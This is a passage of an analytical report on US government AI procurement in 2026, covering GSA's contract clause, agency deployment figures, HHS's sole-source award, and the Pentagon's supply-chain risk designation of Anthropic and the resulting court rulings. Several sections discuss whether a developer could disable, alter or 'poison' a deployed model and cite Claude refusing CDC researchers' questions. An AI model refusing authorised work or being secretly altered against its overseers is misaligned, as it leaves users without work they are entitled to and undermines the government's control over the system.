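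The second draft, of 17 June, was milder. GSA dropped the "any lawful" licence and replaced the ban on foreign components with a duty to maximise the use of models from American companies, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It also limited the clause to large language models that process government data. But the draft still required suppliers to ensure that their models followed "unbiased AI principles" and to pass obligations down to four kinds of subcontractor.

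Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to those principles and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but called the subcontracting duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Its objection is reasonable because a company that publishes its weights may have no contract with the firm that runs the model for an agency, and no access to the agency's data. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that obligations should depend on who handles the data, regardless of who made the model.

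GSA largely accepted that argument in the version it issued on 28 September. A subcontractor now has duties only if it handles government data. The clause applies when an agency buys a product in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. It generally doesn't cover a supplier's internal use of a chatbot.

GSA changed the neutrality requirement most, removing the ban on building in partisan judgments and almost every mention of "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users ask for facts or analysis, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Suppliers can show they made an effort much more easily than they can prove a model is neutral.

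The government nevertheless kept broad powers to judge a model's answers. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend use of a model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed the problem. A supplier that made every reasonable effort could therefore still lose the work if officials disliked the answers. Its liability is smaller, though, because it pays no more than 25% of the order's value in decommissioning costs if the government terminates for cause.

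Contractors must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. They have seven days to report a material change that makes a model noticeably more biased, less accurate or less constrained by its safeguards. A developer that loosens its safeguards for all customers would therefore have to tell its government customers, a notice many buyers of commercial software could not expect.

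Contractors don't have to pass foreign-ownership requirements down for an open model if its developer publishes the architecture, weights, code and training data. They still have to if the developer publishes only the weights, as with many of the best-known "open" models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes that the clause still overrides a contractor's commercial agreements, which is one of industry's main complaints. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the override applies to terms that conflict with the clause. Now that GSA has removed the "any lawful" licence, a developer's usage policy appears less likely to conflict with the clause, though an agency could still negotiate such a licence separately.

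The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and GSA planned to add it to its schedule contracts on 6 November. It is a class deviation, an authorised departure from GSA's own acquisition regulation, and stays in force until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. GSA has promised another comment period for that rulemaking but has given no date. Contracting officers decide whether to add the clause to existing contracts. In October, *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reported that some commenters on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

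### What deployment has produced

Most of the available figures measure access to AI rather than use. Birgit Smeltzer, a GSA official, said in May 2026 that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI under OneGov, making it available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*. That total can include employees who have never used it. OpenAI reports more than a million users in federal, state and local government, but hasn't said how many use ChatGPT regularly.

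Anthropic said in October that about 500 federal, state and local organisations were using Claude. It also said that weekly active users of Claude for Government had increased about eightfold since February, and that usage across federal civilian agencies had grown about twentyfold in a year. Weekly users are a better measure than licences. But Anthropic gave no starting figures, so usage may still be low despite this growth. Some agencies had switched Claude off for part of that time.

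Anthropic's evidence on productivity is weaker. Business Today (2026) relayed the company's account of a four-week pilot with 34 developers in 10 Utah state agencies, in which 71% (about 24 people) reported saving at least 20 hours. If the savings covered the whole four weeks, each of them gained at least five hours a week, which would be valuable. But people are poor judges of how long a task would otherwise have taken, and the published account mentions no comparison group. Anthropic also said that one state team used Claude to respond to a ransomware attack in eight minutes instead of the usual two to three days. Business Today noted that nobody had independently verified these claims.

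OpenAI has a comparable figure from Pennsylvania, where state employees in a ChatGPT pilot saved an average of about 95 minutes a day, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Offers Claude to US Government Workers for $1*. Such numbers don't show what the workers did with the time, or whether the public got faster or better service.

Independent auditors have so far mainly counted uses of AI. In July 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported that the agencies it reviewed had listed 282 uses of generative AI in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. The count relied on the agencies' own inventories and predates the OneGov deals. It is good evidence that interest was growing fast before the near-free offers, but it can't show whether the tools improved the agencies' work. To find that out, an auditor would need to compare similar work done with and without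 a model, including the time spent correcting the model's mistakes.

National laboratories have been large early users. Anthropic said in 2025 that 10,000 scientists and researchers at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear-weapons and research laboratory in California, were already using Claude.

President Trump launched the Energy Department's Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up research by connecting the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models. A month later, the department announced collaboration agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. These partnerships resemble the work on the nuclear classifier more than a OneGov order, because the laboratories contribute data and expertise that the developers lack. The announcement is evidence of the developers' interest, but published research will be needed to show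 whether the mission speeds up science.

### Cheap entry and the cost of leaving

Critics worry that near-free prices lead agencies to depend on a product before they have budgeted for it. Staff learn one system, programmers connect it to the agency's files, and managers redesign work around it. Once the offer ends, switching to a rival's model costs money even if that model is just as good. Smeltzer has said that prices will "eventually increase".

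The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave its workforce access to Claude in December 2025, after Anthropic's $1 offer. In October 2026, when that offer was about to expire, HHS announced that it would award Anthropic a contract without competition. It argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which it described as chat, drafting, summarising, data analysis and similar functions. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, told FedScoop (*HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*) that the notice looked like an admission of dependence.

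Her criticism is persuasive because several companies sell those functions. HHS is in effect arguing that only Anthropic can supply Claude, but the same could be said of any branded product and its maker. HHS later said the contract would be a six-month bridge to keep vital services running. Tillipman replied that this weakened its case, because the end date of the $1 offer had been public and HHS could have prepared for it.

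The reply to the critics is that agencies have several suppliers and can switch between them. HHS's experience supports this side too. When Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, HHS disabled Claude, and the Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS, began moving its Elsa chatbot from Claude to Google's Gemini. FedScoop's *HHS sole-source award to Anthropic continues to raise questions* quotes David Timm, another lawyer at Burr & Forman, as saying that HHS had managed to "muddle through", presumably with other models. He thought this made it hard for HHS to claim that it now needs Claude.

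But getting by under a presidential order doesn't mean that switching was easy. HHS had to stop using Claude however difficult that was, and it went back when it could. Having several suppliers protects the government as a whole better than it protects a single office that has built its work around one of them. An office that uses a model for general chat and drafting can probably switch with some staff retraining. Switching is harder for an office that has connected a model to its databases, tested it on its own cases and obtained a new authority to operate for the resulting system.

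Competition has kept prices down for now. FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* reported that Google extended its $0.47 offer to 28 February 2027 instead of following OpenAI and Anthropic to token prices in the autumn. Some agencies have used OneGov prices as leverage in their own negotiations, according to Smeltzer. That leverage will shrink if the remaining near-free offers expire in early 2027, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's discounts run for nearly two years after that.

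HHS plans to replace its bridge contract with an agreement that several suppliers can compete to join. If its offices can then switch models without a long interruption, the low entry price will have given HHS an inexpensive trial. But if most offices stay with Claude mainly because switching is too much trouble, that would support Tillipman's concern that a low entry price can lock agencies in.

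## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses

HHS and other civilian agencies stopped using Claude in early 2026 because of a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon (also called the Department of War since September 2025). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to lift most of its restrictions but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill people without a human decision. Two federal courts have disagreed about whether the government's response was legal.

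### Claude at the Pentagon before the dispute

By July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's agreement was to run for two years and help the department use AI across its work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which describes the dispute in detail.

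American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. The Pentagon's records from this period contain no concern that the company was a supply-chain risk.

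Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited the two uses that later caused the dispute. The policy bound the Pentagon only by contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see what Pentagon staff asked Claude to do, so it would probably have learned of a violation only if somebody told it.

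### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic that it would have to drop its restrictions and allow the Pentagon and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up all but two of the restrictions. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged e-mails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term, which left Michael little room to compromise.

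Anthropic had a different reason for each refusal. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could have grave consequences. In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei said some uses of AI were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

On surveillance, the company argued that AI had changed what was possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". An agency might, for example, lawfully hold many scattered records about millions of people but lack the staff to combine them. A model could combine them with little labor, and a promise to obey the law would not prevent this. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

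Amodei denied that the company wanted a say in military operations. He wrote that Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided against using Anthropic.

Hegseth said the Pentagon "must have full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". When he met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which would ever hold a veto over it.

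Michael gave an example of what such a veto could mean in a court declaration, which said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. An officer in the middle of an operation can't reasonably wait for a supplier to answer the phone. MeriTalk quoted Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, making the constitutional argument that authority over the military belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

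Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made a more measured case on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objected to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier the military depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

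Anthropic's argument about weapons is easier to defend than its argument about surveillance, because a developer knows a lot about where its model fails. But the weapons argument should no longer apply if later models become reliable enough, whereas better models would make surveillance easier and leave that objection in place. On surveillance, the Pentagon can fairly reply that Congress, not a contractor, decides what the government may do to its citizens. Even so, a company can decline work it thinks wrong, and the Pentagon can buy from someone else. The dispute could have ended that way if Hegseth had accepted Amodei's offer of an orderly exit.

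### From an ultimatum to a designation

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it did not, he said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. He would have struggled to justify both, because the designation is for suppliers too dangerous to use, while invoking the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

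Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help.

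Hegseth posted his own announcement on X a little over an hour later. He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this meant that these companies could not use Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as writing advertisements. Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

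Civilian agencies acted within hours. GSA removed Claude from USAi, its AI service for federal agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. The NNSA, which had built the nuclear classifier with Anthropic, told its teams to pause work that used the company's models and sent Anthropic stop-work orders. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the announcements meant for them.

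The Pentagon took the formal steps afterwards. On Monday 2 March, Michael completed a four-page memorandum on the risk, and on 3 March Hegseth signed the determination under two statutes. Anthropic received the notices on 4 March. According to CGTN (2026), no American company had been publicly designated under these laws before.

Michael warned in the memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He said the risk had grown during the negotiations, as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, wanted an approval role in operations, and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use of Claude that the existing contract allowed.

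On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The e-mail cast doubt on whether Michael believed his own claim, made two days earlier, that Anthropic might sabotage military software. It became some of Anthropic's best evidence when the company sued on 9 March.

### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic had to bring two cases because the statutes have different routes to court. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) lets an excluded supplier petition the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit within 60 days (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). In a federal district court in California, Anthropic challenged the designation under the other statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's post.

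Section 3252, which applies only to the Pentagon, lets the defense secretary exclude a source from procurements for national-security systems, such as those that control weapons or process intelligence. Congress wrote it because the globalisation of the technology industry had left military networks open to attack through their suppliers. The statute defines the danger as the risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national-security system.

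FASCSA lets executive agencies exclude suppliers, both as prime contractors and as subcontractors. Its definition of supply chain risk is close to the one in the older Section 3252, but it replaces "adversary" with "any person" and "otherwise subvert" with "otherwise manipulate". Sabotage and subversion imply bad intent, but manipulation may not, since the word can also mean simply operating or controlling something.

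Both statutes require a written finding that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Neither allows the defense secretary to forbid a contractor's private dealings with an excluded company. Hegseth's post on X went beyond both statutes by banning commercial activity, and the government later conceded that no statute supported the ban.

### The California ruling

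On 26 March Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction, an order that preserves the existing situation while a case continues. It blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's directive on X and the Section 3252 designation. She was not reviewing the FASCSA determination, which stayed in force. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) reported that she entered final judgment and vacated the Section 3252 designation, ending its legal effect.

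Lin read the statute as covering covert attacks by hostile parties, which are quite different from a company openly refusing a contract term, even stubbornly. She wrote that many technology suppliers could slip something harmful into an update if they wanted to, so the Pentagon needed some reason to think that Anthropic would. Its only grounds were that the company had asked questions and criticised the government in public.

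The technical evidence badly weakened the Pentagon's case. Anthropic's witnesses explained that a Claude model deployed on the Pentagon's systems is static, and that the company can't access it, alter it or shut it off. Anthropic can only supply a new model to replace it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The government offered no evidence against this testimony.

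In a declaration on 17 March, Michael said Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and wrote instead about the risk in model updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude.

The government's argument about updates is stronger than its abandoned argument about a remote switch, because testers can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, and nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code. But the government did not argue that its own tests would fail, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model. It also controls when a new version goes into use, so it did not need to act against Anthropic within days.

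Lin found procedural faults as well. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measures were available, but the Pentagon's records contained no evidence that anyone had considered any. His letters to congressional committees lacked the discussion of alternatives that Section 3252 requires. The Pentagon's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating with the company at the time, provided it instead.

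The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied the usual test for First Amendment retaliation. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech. Judge Lin held that the government had not proved this. She wrote that the usage restrictions had existed for two years without trouble and that Hegseth threatened the designation only after the disagreement had reached the press.

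This part of her reasoning is the most open to dispute. Anthropic refused and made its public statements at nearly the same time, so the timing fits either explanation. Hegseth also demanded a signature in his ultimatum and did not mention silence, which suggests that a company that signed quietly would have avoided punishment. Lin answered that the government's filings described a risk of secret tampering that would remain regardless of the contract's terms. Her answer shows that the government's later argument was inconsistent, but not what Hegseth would have done on 27 February if Anthropic had agreed.

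The breadth of the punishment is better evidence of retaliation. A refused contract term can explain why the Pentagon would end a contract, but not why the housing regulator had to stop using Claude or why the Army's suppliers had to stop dealing with Anthropic altogether. Trump and Hegseth's words also suggest retaliation. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling".

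Lin also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply before the government acted. The Fifth Amendment gives this protection to a company that the government both stigmatises and strips of a legal right, in this case the right to compete for federal work. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier for Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". That ruling required advance notice unless the government could show a particular need for urgency.

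Lin did not accept all of Anthropic's claims. She rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had cited procurement statutes only in passing. She also rejected some claims about agencies, including HHS, that had taken only interim steps. She repeated that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

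The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April, Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the FASCSA determination while they considered the case, but agreed to hear it quickly. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon gets vital AI during an active military conflict.

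Anthropic had told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. In response, the government cited news reports that the company's revenue was growing in the spring. Lin gave the reports little weight because her injunction was in force at the time. But the FASCSA determination was also in force, so the reports suggest that the narrower exclusion did much less damage than the wider bans would have done.

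At the hearing on 19 May, Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Katsas worried more about future models, because "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today". Rao described Claude as "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

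The court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined him. They asked only whether Hegseth's finding of risk was reasonable, and they resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because the case concerned national security. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes their central holding, that the definition of risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

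This let them disagree with Lin's result without disputing her findings. They had "no quarrel" with her conclusions about Section 3252 and "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions". But they read "otherwise manipulate" in FASCSA to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so a well-meaning supplier could also be a risk. If a court requires malice, it has to ask why Anthropic would sabotage its customer, and the Pentagon had no good answer. Control over the product is much easier to establish, because Anthropic plainly designs Claude and decides what it will refuse.

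The majority found "ample support" for the decision. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes how the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on Anthropic's assertion that a potential Pentagon operation would violate its terms of use. Katsas also cited the company's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. He concluded that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design the model not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary.

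Both episodes look weaker in Lin's account. The refusals seem to be those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the commercial Claude instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The other episode appears to be the one Michael described, in which an unnamed Anthropic executive raised questions with a Pentagon software supplier about an operation. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

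Still, the CDC's experience shows how a supplier can cause trouble without malice or remote access. Anthropic cannot switch off a deployed model, but the model keeps any refusals Anthropic trained into it, and a commander who discovers one during an operation has a serious problem. The Pentagon's testing before deployment should catch most such refusals, though probably not all. The remaining doubt was enough to meet a standard that requires only that the fear be reasonable.

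Henderson dissented. According to Steptoe, she read FASCSA to require the same malicious intent as Section 3252, and so would have found that the Pentagon had used FASCSA unlawfully. She had said at the hearing that she saw no evidence of maliciousness, despite Michael's "best efforts" to supply it. The majority did not find any either, so if her reading of the statute is right, Anthropic should have won.

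The change from "adversary" to "any person" gives the majority a respectable textual argument. The words around the disputed phrase support Henderson's reading. The list begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and lawyers usually read a general term at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind. The practical consequences also favour her reading. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that counts as manipulation, a defense secretary could exclude any developer over a safeguard he dislikes, as long as he could persuade a court that his fear was reasonable.

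The D.C. Circuit also disagreed with Lin on the constitutional claims. It accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the Pentagon had acted against the company, but found no link between the speech and the action. In its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that officials considered essential. The judges had hinted at this in April. Their order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), described the company's refusal as the impetus for the determination.

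The two courts also judged different acts. Lin reviewed Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on commerce, which are hard to explain as contract management. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion from Pentagon procurement, which is easier to explain that way. But Hegseth signed both determinations on the same day, and part of the justification was Michael's complaint about Anthropic's behaviour in the press. That complaint is hard to reconcile with the majority's account of a purely contractual decision.

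On due process, the majority held that prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion afterwards were enough. Anthropic had asked the Pentagon to reconsider, received its decision in early June, and filed a second petition, which the court joined to the first. The majority also excused the Pentagon's procedural shortcomings, reasoning that hearing from Anthropic earlier "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. That may well be true, since he had announced the decision as final on 27 February. But this reasoning makes it easier to excuse an official for not hearing the other side the more firmly he has made up his mind in advance.

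### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either before the same three judges or before the full court (*en banc*). The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* lists the company's four objections. Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also says that Hegseth bypassed FASCSA's requirements for notice and response, that the ruling conflicts with the circuit's due process precedents, and that the majority ignored direct evidence of retaliation.

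The conflict over due process may be the most useful of these for getting a rehearing, since full courts rehear cases partly to keep their decisions consistent. In August the same circuit said in Hesai's case that it could not presume a chance to respond would have made no difference, but in September it presumed this about Anthropic. The government might argue that the cases differ because the Pentagon treated Anthropic's as urgent, though the Pentagon also allowed six months for removing Claude, which makes the urgency harder to believe.

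Seventeen former national-security officials, who had served under presidents of both parties, supported Anthropic in a brief on 20 October. MeriTalk reported that they included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and the former national security advisers Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice. They said an agency should identify a threat, assess its consequences, consider alternatives and record its reasons before it acts. The Pentagon had announced its decision four days before the formal determination, and the former officials called "conclusion first and justification later" the hallmark of pretext.

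The former officials also warned that developers would hesitate to adopt safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation. This is plausible for a company that depends on military sales, but less so for Anthropic, which kept its two restrictions after losing the Pentagon's business. Other developers have accepted broader terms.

A think tank aligned with Trump used Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier models against the company in a brief opposing a rehearing, according to *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026). The warnings support the idea that models can behave unpredictably, but they apply equally to the models of Anthropic's competitors, so they give little reason to exclude only Anthropic.

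On 18 November the government filed its own opposition, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026). That is hard to accept, because the majority's definition applies to every supplier that builds limits into its product, and civilian agencies as well as the Pentagon can use FASCSA. The government has a better argument if it can show that the ruling depends on facts specific to Anthropic, such as the company's refusal of a term that the Pentagon demands in all its AI contracts.

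As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. That day Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would, because it had reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018. Those reversals show that the full court is willing to step in, but they are weak grounds for a forecast, since appeals courts turn down most requests for full-court rehearing and three cases in eight years is a small sample.

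### What the exclusion covers now

As of late November 2026, both rulings were in effect because they concern different statutes. Lin's judgment removed the Section 3252 designation, Hegseth's ban on commercial activity and the agencies' authority to carry out Trump's order. The D.C. Circuit left the FASCSA determination in place.

| Who | What they may not do | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon | Enforce the Section 3252 designation or Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic | Remove Claude from its systems and exclude Anthropic from its contracts and subcontracts |
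| Defence contractors and subcontractors | Use Anthropic's products in their work for the Pentagon | Use them in commercial work and in work for other agencies |
| Civilian agencies | Cut Anthropic off on the strength of Trump's February order | Buy and use Claude, or lawfully choose another supplier |
| Companies with no Pentagon work | No restriction | Buy and use Claude |

The D.C. Circuit held that Hegseth was allowed to exclude Anthropic, but the ruling doesn't require him to, so he or a successor could reverse the decision without going back to court. Parts of the government have kept working with Anthropic, and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, has used the company's Mythos model.

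Contractors face more uncertainty than the table suggests. To apply the exclusion broadly, the Pentagon must post a formal exclusion order on the System for Award Management, the government's website for contractors. In October, Steptoe noted that it had still not done so. Some contractors had received direct instructions to remove Anthropic's products from particular systems and deliverables. Others have to work out for themselves what applies to them.

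The Pentagon has also suggested that contractors may not use excluded products on certain systems, even for tasks outside a government contract. For example, a company that keeps military data on a network where its accountants use Claude for payroll might have to remove Claude from that network, even though the accountants are not working for the Pentagon. Steptoe thinks such a rule may exceed what FASCSA allows, and neither court has ruled on it.

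## Contract terms for national security work after the June 2026 memorandum

When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, it needed other frontier models for its classified work. Claude had been the first commercial language model cleared for classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their products there. A month later President Trump signed NSPM-11, which specifies what military and intelligence agencies should demand from such suppliers.

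### The agreements of May 2026

The White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11 covers the agreements in two sentences, without naming any of the eight companies or quoting any terms. It does not disclose what each developer accepted on surveillance and weapons, who can change the safeguards, or whether the developer's own engineers stay involved.

Hegseth's January order to put an "any lawful use" term in the Pentagon's AI contracts is the best guide to their wording. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the order implied that the Pentagon would also reassess its earlier restraints. Agreements announced four months later presumably contain the term, unless officials made exceptions for particular companies.

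The term has different effects on the two uses that Anthropic refused. The Constitution and several statutes limit surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon cannot change those by itself. For autonomous weapons, the law of armed conflict sets general limits, but the specific American rules are in DOD Directive 3000.09, an internal policy that the defense secretary can rewrite. If the Pentagon promises in a contract only to follow its own policy, it can change the limit after the developer has signed. A contract that named the version in force at signing would protect the developer better.

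A developer may also tell the public that its agreement rules out certain uses. This shows how the company understands the deal, but the Pentagon has to honour those restrictions only if they are in the contract. A developer has some chance of noticing a forbidden use if it hosts the model itself and has security-cleared staff working alongside the users. If it hands over a copy instead, it has to rely, as Anthropic did, on somebody telling it.

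### NSPM-11 clause by clause

The memorandum doesn't name any company, but Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Breaking Defense that there was "absolutely no question" that it came from the Anthropic dispute.

The memorandum's central demand is that no company be able to disable a system on which American forces depend, prevent its use or materially change it without the government's approval. Because the demand covers what a supplier is able to do, a developer that had never disabled a system would still fall short if it could. Agencies may meet the demand "through contractual clauses or other means". The other means may matter more, because a developer that promises not to disable a system is still able to, whereas it cannot reach a copy running on the government's own servers.

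The same paragraph of the White House text requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Steerability means the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, and controllability means the ability to monitor and correct it. Neither definition specifies who should have the ability, so a developer that trains a model to refuse certain requests could disagree with a commander whose request it refuses about whether the model is well steered.

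The termination clause concerns companies with a repeated "pattern of conduct" against the policy. Breaking Defense describes it as covering any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI, but the wording is less definite. The memorandum never uses the phrase "all lawful uses" and does not expressly forbid developers to negotiate limits. To end a contract over a usage policy, an official would have to argue that the policy "prevents use" of the system or makes it less steerable, and that the company had behaved this way more than once.

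The clause also gives agencies little new power. They could already terminate contracts for default or for convenience, but now they have an instruction to do so. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who criticised HHS's award to Anthropic, told Breaking Defense that she was waiting to see what the policy "looks like in a clause". Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, agreed that the effect depends on the contracts officials write.

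Shanahan thought the memorandum could give the administration a "do-over", a new basis for cancelling Anthropic's contracts if it lost in court. Tillipman thought that was unlikely. The question matters less in practice than it seemed to in June, because Judge Lin's August ruling left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. A memorandum also cannot supply the statutory authority that Hegseth's wider ban lacked.

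Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year where a relationship is necessary for national security. The memorandum lists operational imperatives, testing and sharing threat intelligence as possible grounds. Agency heads must report each waiver in writing within 30 days to the president's assistants for science and for national security, and may not delegate this task. The one-year limit applies to each waiver, and the text does not rule out a second one when the first expires. Breaking Defense interpreted the waiver provision as a way for the NSA to keep using Anthropic's Mythos.

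To avoid dependence on one company, the memorandum requires agencies to bring in the most advanced models from multiple vendors and draw on suppliers "large and small". If a commercial product doesn't suit a mission, agencies may customise one or build their own. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* collects separate essays on the memorandum by Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, writes that the government depends on a technology it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from", so it brings in rivals to keep any one company from becoming a choke point.

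Having several suppliers should reduce the power of any single one, though military units would face switching costs much like those of civilian offices. It also does not protect against a restriction that all the suppliers share.

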